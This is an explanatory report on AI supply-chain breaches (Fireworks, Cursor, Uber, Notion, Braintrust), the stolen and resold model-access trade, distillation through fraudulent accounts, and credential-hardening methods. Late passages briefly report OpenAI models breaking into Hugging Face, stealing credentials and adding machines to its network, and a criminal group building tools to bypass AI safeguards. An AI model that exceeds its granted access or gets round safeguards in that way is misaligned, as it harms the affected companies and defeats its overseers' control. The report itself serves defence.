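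The data could have included account holders' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, and account or organisation IDs. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says it did not include passwords, API keys, session tokens, chats or payment details. The company therefore saw no need for customers to change their passwords or keys. In December it clarified that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users, who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site.

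The attacker got a list of people who probably hold credentials for OpenAI's API, but no access to OpenAI itself. The list is useful for phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted company to trick people into revealing their logins. An email with the recipient's correct name and account number looks more convincing than one without them, and OpenAI warned its users to expect such messages.

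Limiting what Mixpanel received kept the loss small. Mixpanel did not have API keys, which an analytics service does not need. It may not have needed names and email addresses either, since a company can usually count visits to a page without knowing who the visitors are.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. Ending the contract prevents Mixpanel from collecting more data about OpenAI's users, but the attacker still has the exported data, including email addresses, which most people keep for years.

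## Inference and monitoring companies that store customers' keys

Mixpanel had no keys to OpenAI's systems, so its breach did OpenAI limited harm. Companies that run, fine-tune or monitor models for others often hold their customers' keys, so an intruder at one of them may be able to get into the customers' systems too. In October 2026 somebody misused internal credentials at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, and three of its customers, Uber, Notion and the code editor Cursor, lost data. At Cursor, the attacker then distributed malware disguised as an Anthropic product.

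### Why these companies need customers' credentials

A customer that only sends prompts to an inference provider gets an API key from the provider and stores it. Many other services need a credential from the customer. To fine-tune a model, for example, the provider has to read training examples that may be in the customer's cloud storage. The customer can upload a copy, or it can give the provider a key to the storage and avoid uploading the files again whenever they change.

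| Service | Credential the customer may hand over | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Key to the customer's cloud storage | Reads training examples |
| Evaluation | Keys to other companies' models and tools | Runs the customer's tests and has a second model score the answers |
| Monitoring | Key to the customer's account with a model provider | Sends old prompts again to compare models or settings |
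| Hosting | Every secret that the customer's program uses | Runs the program |

The company often keeps these keys as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Encrypting them helps if somebody steals a disk, but the service must decrypt a key to use it, and an intruder with enough control over the service can do the same. On 30 October 2026 the hosting company Northflank told its customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables. Some customers had already noticed unauthorized use of their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Breach* (2026). No public evidence connects that breach to the one at Fireworks.

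### Braintrust asks every customer to replace its keys

Braintrust sells software for monitoring AI applications. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, it found that an intruder had entered one of its Amazon Web Services accounts. The account gave access to secrets for connecting to cloud-based AI models, according to Paganini (2026) in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. Braintrust thought the intruder had probably had access to the API keys its customers use to call those models.

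Braintrust locked the account, replaced its own secrets and emailed customers the next day. SecurityWeek reported that the company advised all customers to replace any organisation-level AI keys they used with its service. Braintrust knew of one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage.

Braintrust was sensible to ask every customer to replace its keys, even with so few known cases, because a copied key looks the same as an untouched one and a thief may wait before using it. Braintrust could not revoke the keys itself because they belonged to its customers' accounts with other companies. It finished its own part of the response in about a day, but each customer remained at risk until that customer acted. An organisation-level key can be slow to replace because programs in several departments may depend on it and will stop working unless someone updates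 them.

### What happened at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and helps them train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October it discovered someone was misusing its internal credentials.

Three days later, Fireworks reported in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached environment variables for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

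Fireworks then hired Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported a larger loss in an update on 9 November. The intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. According to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the billing information included addresses, invoices and account balances but no card numbers, which Fireworks does not store.

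Some of the additional loss came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used it to reach the machines and ran an unauthorized workload that exposed more customer data. Fireworks reportedly detected this the same day and saw no further successful intrusion into the systems that serve customers after 25 October. A Fireworks customer could therefore lose data through a hosting company it had no contract with.

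This breach exposed model weights, whereas the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization could only query the model. It is hard to judge how useful the Fireworks weights would be because "incomplete" is ambiguous. It could mean some of the files of a finished model, which would be difficult to use, or a snapshot from an unfinished training run, which might work quite well. If a customer had started from an open-weight model, which anyone could already download, a thief would gain only what the customer's training had added.

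Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on its main inference service or on two other products, Training SDK and Nexus. All three keep no customer data by default, according to 杨. This probably limited the damage, since an intruder can't copy prompts that were never stored. But a customer who asked Fireworks only whether it kept prompts would have received a reassuring answer that didn't cover stored secrets, training files or keys to the customer's own storage.

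### What is still unknown about the first entry

Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. An employee might have typed a password into a fake login page, or malware might have copied a token from a laptop. Other companies can't learn much from the breach until they know which method the intruder used, because a hardware security key would have protected against the fake login page but not the malware.

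It is also unclear when the intrusion began, since 6 October is only the date Fireworks noticed it. The company blames a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, the use or sale of access to language models through stolen credentials. The theft of API keys fits this explanation, but Bot Mutiny could not verify the attribution.

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes the October events as two hacks, while 杨 describes them as two stages of one attack. According to the update Greig quotes, "the unauthorized third party" reached the development machines on 24 October, which suggests that Fireworks believes the same people were responsible both times. If so, they got back in by a different route less than three weeks after Fireworks began removing them.

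### From a key at Fireworks to malware at Cursor

Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models. For training, it shared traces, which are records of what its coding agents had done, in a cloud storage bucket and issued Fireworks a key to read them. The traces were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor was permitted to train on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how an attacker got from this key to Cursor users' computers.

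Cursor had assumed that only Fireworks would use the key. Cursor says Fireworks exposed the key and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. Cursor has since restricted more of its suppliers' credentials to the networks where they are meant to be used, which suggests that this key worked from anywhere. Making the key read-only was right because it kept the attacker from altering or deleting the traces, but the harm a read-only key can do still depends on how sensitive the files are.

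Redaction, the removal of sensitive details before sharing, should have removed all working credentials from those files, but it missed some in a few files. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed. That figure is a good measure of how many customers had to replace keys, but not of the danger to Cursor, because an attacker may need only one credential that gives access to something important.

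The attacker entered several online business tools that Cursor used, with credentials from the traces. The assumption that failed here was that records of agents' work could not give access to Cursor's own systems. Cursor does not explain why the traces contained credentials for its tools. The most likely reason is that its engineers use their own product and some of their sessions ended up in the bucket. Most of the traces were from 2025, so at least some of these credentials had probably stayed valid for most of a year.

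The business tools contained archived source code, customer support emails, usage statistics, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. Companies tend to protect archives and support emails less carefully than the systems that run their product, because they assume these are less important. At Cursor, a credential in the exposed internal data gave the attacker the ability to change what its extension marketplace delivered.

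The marketplace offers add-ons for the editor. It gets them from Open VSX, a public registry, and keeps copies in a cache. On 29 October the attacker put tampered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into this cache. Cursor had assumed that the cached copies matched the originals. The malware was never on Open VSX, so anyone inspecting the extension there would have found nothing wrong, just as LiteLLM's public source code had looked clean in March. Comparing the hash of each cached file with that of the original would have revealed the change, provided the attacker could not also alter the stored hashes.

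Finally, users trusted that an extension with Anthropic's name and usual identifier came from Anthropic. The tampered version was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. At most 5,000 users received it. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor* (2026) notes that this figure counts possible deliveries, not confirmed infections.

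The malware collected details about the computer and tried to set up lasting remote access, which failed on most machines because the code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The malware could still leave behind the attacker's login key and some background scripts, so uninstalling the extension was not enough. Cursor told affected users to replace every credential accessible from the machine.

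Anthropic's systems were not involved, and neither was Microsoft's separate extension marketplace, according to a Microsoft statement reported by Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. The attacker could use Anthropic's name without compromising any of Anthropic's credentials. The theft of the first key also put companies that had no dealings with Fireworks at risk, because an AI lab whose engineers used Cursor could have installed the malware.

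Cursor distributes its editor from a code hosting system that is separate from the marketplace. The attacker never reached that system, and the keys that sign Cursor's releases were not exposed. Tampering with an official update would have affected far more people than tampering with one extension, so this separation was probably the most valuable protection Cursor had.

Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company disabled the Fireworks key and began replacing others. Cursor does not say when this happened, but its account places it before the release of the malicious extension. If that order is right, the attacker published the malware after losing access to the original key, using another credential collected during the intrusion. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked. It then replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems,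 including those it had no reason to think were stolen.

### Why agents' records contain secrets

A coding agent often needs credentials to do its work. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why a program can't connect to its database. The agent reads the password in a configuration file and tries to connect with a command that includes it. The database returns an error message that repeats part of the password. The trace now contains the secret in three places and in different forms, although the developer never typed it.

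Companies keep traces to find faults and train better agents. They can use software to remove secrets from the traces automatically, but it has to recognise the secrets first. Many API keys are easy to find because they begin with a standard prefix, but a database password can be any word or number, which makes it harder to recognise. Even a filter that catches 99.9% of secrets would miss ten in a collection of traces containing 10,000.

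Redaction can also miss an entire part of the record. A security bulletin from IBM describes such a flaw in the software that connects applications to LangSmith, a monitoring service. Models often send an answer in small pieces as they generate it. The software redacted the complete inputs and outputs but also stored these pieces unredacted. A customer who had switched on redaction could therefore still have had the model's unredacted answers in storage. New versions fix the flaw, but updating does not redact records already stored or shared.

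After the attack, Cursor began scanning its code repositories for secrets and extended the scans to other internal data. Scanning should find many old credentials, but only after they have been stored, and an intruder may find them first. Removing secrets before the software writes the record is safer. Keeping them from the agent is safer still. For instance, a separate program can add the credential to a request after the agent has written it. Anthropic's rule that outside testers keep API keys out of the sandbox has the same effect.

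AI labs have the same problem with their own records. The transcripts that Anthropic searched in its review of past tests could include credentials unless the company has been careful about what its models can read. A supplier with access to such transcripts for grading or training may hold working keys that neither it nor the lab has listed.

### Uber's alerts did not fire

The attacker reached Uber's data more directly, without a chain of stolen credentials. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the intruder read files there using Fireworks' own valid credentials, as David describes. The files contained drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people, replacing the much smaller partial counts in the first news reports.

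Uber had set up alerts for unauthorized access to the environment, but "no alerts were triggered" because the intruder used the supplier's credentials, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). To catch the intruder, the alerts would have had to detect changes in how those credentials were used, such as a new network address or an unusually large download. It is unknown whether there were any such changes, since an intruder working from inside Fireworks' systems might have used the same addresses as its staff.

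It is not entirely clear which company was better placed to notice the breach. According to *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Fireworks told Uber on 9 October that somebody had used the credentials to access Uber's account with Fireworks. In David's version, the credentials gave access to Uber's own cloud environment. Both may be accurate if access to one led to access to the other. The labs had found with Irregular's test environment that responsibility for monitoring shared systems is easy to misunderstand.

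The intruder accessed the data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began containing it, so at least one credential evidently still worked. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks on 9 October, after the warning, and established four days later that the intruder had reached personal information. Uber has not identified any misuse of that information, but drivers can't easily change a licence number or a date of birth, so the information will be useful to thieves for years.

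### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify its customers' AI chats. Fireworks received the text of these chats, and the classifications went into Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain only artificial test material. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and a day later it deleted everything it had stored there.

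On 6 November Fireworks warned Notion that customer data might be involved after all, and two days later it supplied the final set of affected files. They contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, Notion had kept these transcripts from showing who had written a chat or which workspace it came from. It had also left out the results of tool calls, which are the text a model gets back when it searches a document or runs a program. This was a good decision because, as Cursor's traces suggest, an agent can pick up secrets from such results without its user noticing.

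But people also paste passwords and keys into chats, and removing the author's name does little to protect these, since a thief can use an API key without knowing whose it is. By 12 November Notion was advising affected customers to replace any credentials they had shared with its AI. Five days later, *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that Notion had found other companies' API keys in the exposed data. The breach of one supplier's chat records could therefore give an attacker access to services that had no connection with Notion or Fireworks.

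### One intrusion or several

Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace their losses to Fireworks, and all three incidents came to light after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. As David notes, no public statement confirms that one intruder was behind all three, though that would be a natural conclusion. The dates only partly settle the question.

The intrusion of 24 October can't explain Uber's loss, which happened on 7 October. It could explain Notion's, since Fireworks did not warn Notion until November. But the intruder might also have copied Notion's files earlier without Fireworks realising. Cursor has not said publicly when the attacker copied its traces. Cursor's key could have been among the secrets Fireworks reported in its first bulletin, or the attacker could have found it on the development machines later in the month.

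The simplest explanation is still that one group with the internal credentials was behind both events, and Fireworks' wording about the two supports this. But criminals do sell or share stolen credentials, so one group could have broken into Fireworks and another could have attacked Cursor with a key stolen from Fireworks. In that case, stopping the original intruder would not stop others who had received copies of what it stole. Either way, each customer has to replace its own exposed credentials.

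## Shared, stolen and resold access to models

Fireworks blamed its October breach on a group that practises LLMjacking, which relies on stolen credentials. People a lab never chose can also reach its models without stealing credentials. An authorised user can share access willingly, as a contractor apparently did with the Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview. A reseller can also open its own accounts and pass other people's requests through them.

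| Route | Credential the lab sees | Who pays the lab | Who is likely to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing sharing | The rightful holder's | The holder, or nobody if the usage is free | Nobody involved |
| Theft | The victim's | The victim | The victim, after noticing the bill |
| Resale through the reseller's accounts | The reseller's, sometimes under a false name | The reseller, sometimes with promotional credit | Nobody involved |

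A partner list determines who receives a credential, but it does not stop access from being shared, stolen or resold once the lab has issued one. The server that answers a request checks only the credential, which is genuine in all three cases.

The list does help by making it harder for resellers to get access in the first place. Anyone can try to open thousands of accounts for a public model, but a reseller who wants a restricted model has to pass the lab's vetting or find an approved organisation willing to sell access. After that, one approved account can serve hundreds of people. Resellers typically run a proxy, a server that takes a buyer's prompt, sends it to the lab with the reseller's key and returns the answer. The lab sees a single customer using its own key from its usual network address, so restricting the key to that address would not stop the resale.

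### Customers who sell what they don't use

Some legitimate customers sell their access. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes startups that sell surplus AI credits to brokers, who resell them. Lenhard, who is building a product in this field, wrote to several brokers. One offered an account that could spend $100,000 a day, and would give buyers a proxy address instead of the keys. A separate message, forwarded by a founder, advertised OpenAI and Claude models at 40 to 50% below list price. These are sales pitches, so they are better evidence that the trade exists than of its size.

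Most AI companies already forbid or limit sharing access to their services. Hou, Wang and colleagues read the terms of 62 AI services for *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) and found that 48 restricted account sharing and 50 restricted passing the service on to others. They also found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to such services into an API for other uses. One made a restaurant chain's customer support chatbot answer programming questions.

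People created 93% of those projects in 2026. This suggests rapid growth, although older projects may have disappeared from GitHub before the researchers looked. The count covers only free access, so it is weak evidence about restricted models, but it shows that terms of service alone don't prevent sharing.

### The trade in stolen access

Thieves can sell an API key or session token directly, but many customers prefer something that works like an ordinary AI service. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has seen criminals divide the work accordingly. Some break into companies and collect credentials, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that combine access from many sources and resell it. If one stolen key stops working, the gateway can switch to another without the customer noticing.

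Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that a marketplace called silver.inc offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the official price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Microsoft has sued one such group, which it calls Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how the network collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built tools to bypass the services' safeguards. Others adapted the tools and sold them with access, often at several price levels, along with instructions for producing harmful material such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

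In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people. A court order let it seize a website the group depended on, and members began to blame each other. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers to say that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was trying to incriminate others and may have exaggerated.

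The customers in that case wanted a widely sold model without its safeguards. Anyone can buy the underlying service legally, so the stolen accounts were useful because the group had altered them and because they hid users' identities.

### How large the trade is

Nobody has a reliable total. The available measurements count different things, and most come from companies that sell security services.

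Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled several LLMjacking cases in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These were the worst cases Mandiant saw, and a typical theft may cost far less.

A bill of that size gives the victim a reason to investigate, but a partner with free usage may get no such warning. Anthropic promised Glasswing's members free credits, so someone using a member's key might have spent credits that the member was not watching closely.

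Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 computers infected with infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy saved logins. Okta found thousands of session tokens that still worked and dozens of working API keys. The tokens were for large technology companies as well as AI providers, so only some would have given access to a model. However, these counts cover only one release on one channel.

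### Why people buy it

Resold access attracts buyers with its low price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 Chinese resellers, and the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8% from official prices. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about two US cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard's own summary gives $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which seems to confuse the two currencies.) A reseller who paid full price for that usage would lose money, so resellers must be getting access for less, such as through stolen keys or free credits, unless customers are not getting what they ordered.

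Many buyers have no official alternative, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and OpenAI's API is unavailable there too. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six businesses in one Beijing office building that sell access to both companies' models. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

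Customers of unofficial resellers include researchers with ordinary purposes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked at papers from two leading 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used commercial models through an API. Of these, 21 used a "shadow API", the paper's term for an unofficial service that sells access to well-known models without disclosing how it gets them. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers. Anonymous operators ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the end of the study.

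Anonymity matters more to criminals, because the lab's records lead to the reseller or to the victim of a theft. If the lab closes the account, the attacker can move to another one. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that security firm Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, which meant the keys' owners were paying for attacks on other people.

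On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked resold access to actual attacks. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It thought the cost of such attacks had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used resellers, and its mention of open models suggests that closing down the resellers would inconvenience many attackers without stopping them. It found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

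A restricted model should be worth more to a buyer than one that is just expensive, because it may be months before a free model matches it. But there is little public evidence that resellers have obtained models such as Mythos, and an advertisement for one would not prove that the seller had access.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three popular shadow APIs by comparing the style of their answers with that of the official models' answers. Eleven failed the check and three more differed substantially. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Some buyers probably paid for a well-known model and got a cheaper one, although a failed check doesn't prove that the seller substituted another model.

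### Fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude

Access through a reseller can also help a competitor build its own model. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but it mainly requires a large number of answers, which anyone with query access can collect. Closing the account afterwards doesn't undo what the new model has learned.

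Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were Claude's abilities to program, use software tools and work through multi-step tasks.

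The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The campaigns stood out when Anthropic compared accounts, because hundreds were sending variations of the same prompt. The labs reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

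Anthropic says it is highly confident about which labs were responsible. It relied on network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also matched some of Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the labs' models improved. Anthropic argues that the labs' progress depends significantly on American models, but this argument helps justify export controls that Anthropic supports.

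Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Resellers' customers can therefore get a public model almost as soon as everyone else. A restricted model would take longer to reach them because the fraudulent accounts would not have permission to use it, which is an advantage of partner gating over a regional ban.

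### Keys left in public code

Some keys reach strangers by accident. A programmer may put an API key in a settings file, then publish the file with the rest of a project. In 2025 this happened twice with keys to models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

An xAI employee left a key in code on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and some that appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to use xAI's bug bounty programme, and a few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub.

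The first warning went to the person who made the mistake, who may never have read it. A lab's security team can't revoke a key it doesn't know is public. Taking down the code leaves the key working for anyone who has already copied it, so revocation has to come first.

In July someone outside xAI, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, according to KrebsOnSecurity. It isn't known whether anyone misused either key, but for almost two months a stranger could have queried unreleased models without hacking xAI or knowing anyone there.

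GitGuardian found the first key with software that constantly checks public code for text that looks like a credential. Attackers can run similar searches, and the members of Storm-2139 also collected their credentials from public sources. AI agents make these searches faster and can try the credentials they find. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. The NCSC warned in November that a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes".

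### How far identity checks help

After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

Such checks help mainly by making each account more expensive. Consider two hypothetical prices for getting a false identity past the check. At $10 per identity, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case would have cost a reseller an extra $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange, which a company training a large model could easily afford. At $1,000, the extra cost would be $24 million, or $1.50 per exchange. A reseller could spread the cost by sending more requests through each account, but heavier use is easier to notice.

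Getting past the vetting for restricted models is probably relatively expensive for a reseller. An applicant to Anthropic's cyber programme has to convince Anthropic that it is an organisation with a real need for the model, and a reseller who built a convincing front company could lose the use of it after one investigation.

Identity checks are much less effective against theft, because the stolen credential belongs to someone who passed the check. They also don't prevent people from willingly sharing access. The startups that sell their credits are real startups, and the contractor in the Mythos case had permission to use Anthropic's models, so a stricter check would only have confirmed this.

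Knowing the customer's identity is still useful after the lab discovers the sharing. Microsoft had to begin its lawsuit against unnamed defendants because they had used their victims' credentials. If a verified customer resells access, the lab can trace the credential to that customer and close the account, refuse later applications or sue. A security company that depends on a restricted model therefore has a strong reason not to resell access.

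The threat is weaker for an individual employee or a contractor whose job is about to end. Small-scale sharing is also harder to catch. A broker who sells $100,000 of usage a day will probably show up in the lab's records, but an approved user who occasionally types in a friend's question looks much like any other.

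## Limiting what a credential can do

Identity checks can't stop a verified contractor from lending out an account, so labs also try to make each credential less useful to other people. They can narrow its scope, which limits what someone who steals, borrows or buys it can access, and they can make it fail on any device other than the holder's.

### Six limits on one credential

Suppose a lab hires a contractor to score one unreleased model's answers for ten days. The lab can limit the contractor's credential by model, data, action, location, time and amount of use.

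For a restricted model, the most important limit is the entitlement check, in which the server checks whether the account is on the list of those permitted to use the requested model. A new model's list should start empty, so that existing permissions don't automatically extend to it. Every route to the model needs this check, including cloud hosts and evaluation platforms. The server should also return the same error for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so that people can't use the errors to confirm guessed names.

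Access to data can be limited in much the same way. Cloud storage keeps files in containers called buckets, and a key may open one bucket or all of them. A presigned URL, which is a web address containing a signature, is narrower still and lets its holder download or upload a single file for a set time. It is also a bearer credential. Wiz's *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds* reports that such a link can last up to seven days on S3, Amazon's storage service, and that anyone who finds it in a log can use it until it expires.

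A credential can also be limited to certain actions, such as reading files, changing them, or changing who else has access. The power to change access is especially dangerous. tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, an issue of a security newsletter, describes research by Ioan Criste and Emanuel Ioniță on an Amazon service that stores data for AI search. An intruder with permission to edit the service's access policy could, with a single edit, let an outside account read, write and delete everything the policy covers. Read-only access can be risky too. Wiz found that when a program requests a list of a customer's storage projects at the cloud company Vultr, it also receives the secret keys to them.

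A server can limit where a credential works by accepting it only from listed network addresses. This works best for a program that always runs on the same servers. It protects people's logins less well, because everyone in an office may share one address, including an intruder who controls a computer there.

Time limits make a stolen credential less valuable even if nobody notices the theft. If a thief copies a credential at a random point in its lifetime, on average half of that lifetime remains. That is six months for a key that lasts a year and seven and a half minutes for a token that lasts 15 minutes.

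Caps on requests or spending help most against resale and distillation, which require heavy use. They do little to prevent a cheap but dangerous task, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which could fit within a tester's normal budget.

Limits on how many models a credential opens and how long it lasts multiply each other's effect. An account that opens 12 models all year gives an intruder up to 12 × 365 = 4,380 model-days of access. The contractor in this example needs one model for ten days, or 10 model-days, less than 1/400 as much.

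### Tokens that need a private key

Even with these limits, a bearer credential works for whoever presents it. A sender-constrained token works only for a client (the program making the request) that also has a particular private key. The client signs messages with this key and never sends it to anyone. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out one way of doing this. Their document is an internet standard, also known as RFC 9449, and the process has four steps:

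1. The client creates a private and a public key. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a proof. This is a short signed message containing the public key, the time, a unique identifier, and the method and address of the request.
2. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token tied to that public key.
3. Each time the client uses the token, it signs a new proof, which now also includes a hash of the token.
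4. The server that holds the model or data checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to the same public key. It also compares the method, address, time and token hash in the proof with the actual request, and refuses if any of them is wrong.

If an AI provider used this method, a request might begin like this:

```
POST /v1/messages
Authorization: DPoP THE-TOKEN
DPoP: PROOF-SIGNED-FOR-THIS-REQUEST
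```

A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid proof to go with it, because the token is tied to one public key and the proof must be signed with the matching private key. An old proof is of little use to the thief, since it works only for the same address and for a short time, and the server can refuse a proof whose identifier it has already seen.

The proof does not cover the text of the request. Every prompt to a model may go to the same address, so a thief who obtained a token and a fresh proof could attach a different prompt. To get both, the thief would normally need control of one end of the encrypted connection. Malicious code on the client could also prepare proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere. A server can block proofs prepared in advance by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the server recently chose.

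Mutual TLS is an alternative method that checks that the client has the private key once, when it connects, and this check covers every request sent over that connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server uses it to prove its identity. In mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate, a file containing its public key, and proves that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how the authorization server can put a hash of this certificate in the token. When the client uses the token, the receiving server compares the hash with the certificate on the connection and must refuse the request if they differ.

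Mutual TLS works well between companies' servers but is awkward in web browsers. The server has to ask for a certificate before it can see the token, so providers may need one address for clients with certificates and another for everyone else. If a client that should have a certificate requests a token without one, the standard lets the authorization server either refuse or issue an ordinary bearer token. A lab should have its server refuse, because otherwise an intruder without the certificate could request a bearer token.

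Both methods fail if the thief also copies the private key. The malware in LiteLLM searched for server login keys and configuration files, so it would probably have taken a private key stored in an ordinary file next to the token. The private key is much safer in hardware, or in protected storage that signs messages without releasing the key.

### Short-lived tokens for verified programs

A company can often avoid storing a long-lived secret by using an identity check like the one in trusted publishing. This also works for other workloads, which are programs running in a particular place, such as one build job or one group of cloud servers. The cloud platform confirms the workload's identity, and if the customer has approved that workload, the service issues it a token that lasts minutes or hours.

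In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems and showed how much access an intruder can gain with a reusable key. Tailscale's software joins a company's machines into a private network. According to tl;dr sec's summary of an analysis by Tailscale's Avery Pennarun, an AI agent stole 136 credentials, including a reusable Tailscale key that it used to add 181 machines to Hugging Face's network over four days. Pennarun found no flaw in Tailscale itself, blamed a long-lived key in a place the agent could reach, and advised customers to replace such keys with short-lived tokens for verified workloads.

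Tailscale has an interest in clearing its own product, but the advice is sound. Without a reusable key in the store, the agent could not have added machines so easily. However, it had full control of one of Hugging Face's machines and might have requested new tokens in that machine's name. Short token lifetimes help most after an intruder has lost access to the workload, because any copied tokens soon stop working.

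### Seats and workspaces for people

A hardware security key is the best available way for people to log in. After login, the browser receives a session token. Unless the website ties that token to the device, it is a bearer credential, which anyone who copies it can use. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping sessions short and requiring the hardware key again before someone opens a restricted model or adds a colleague.

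Many organisations have yet to take simpler precautions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one large analysis, 55% of accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, had users without multi-factor authentication.

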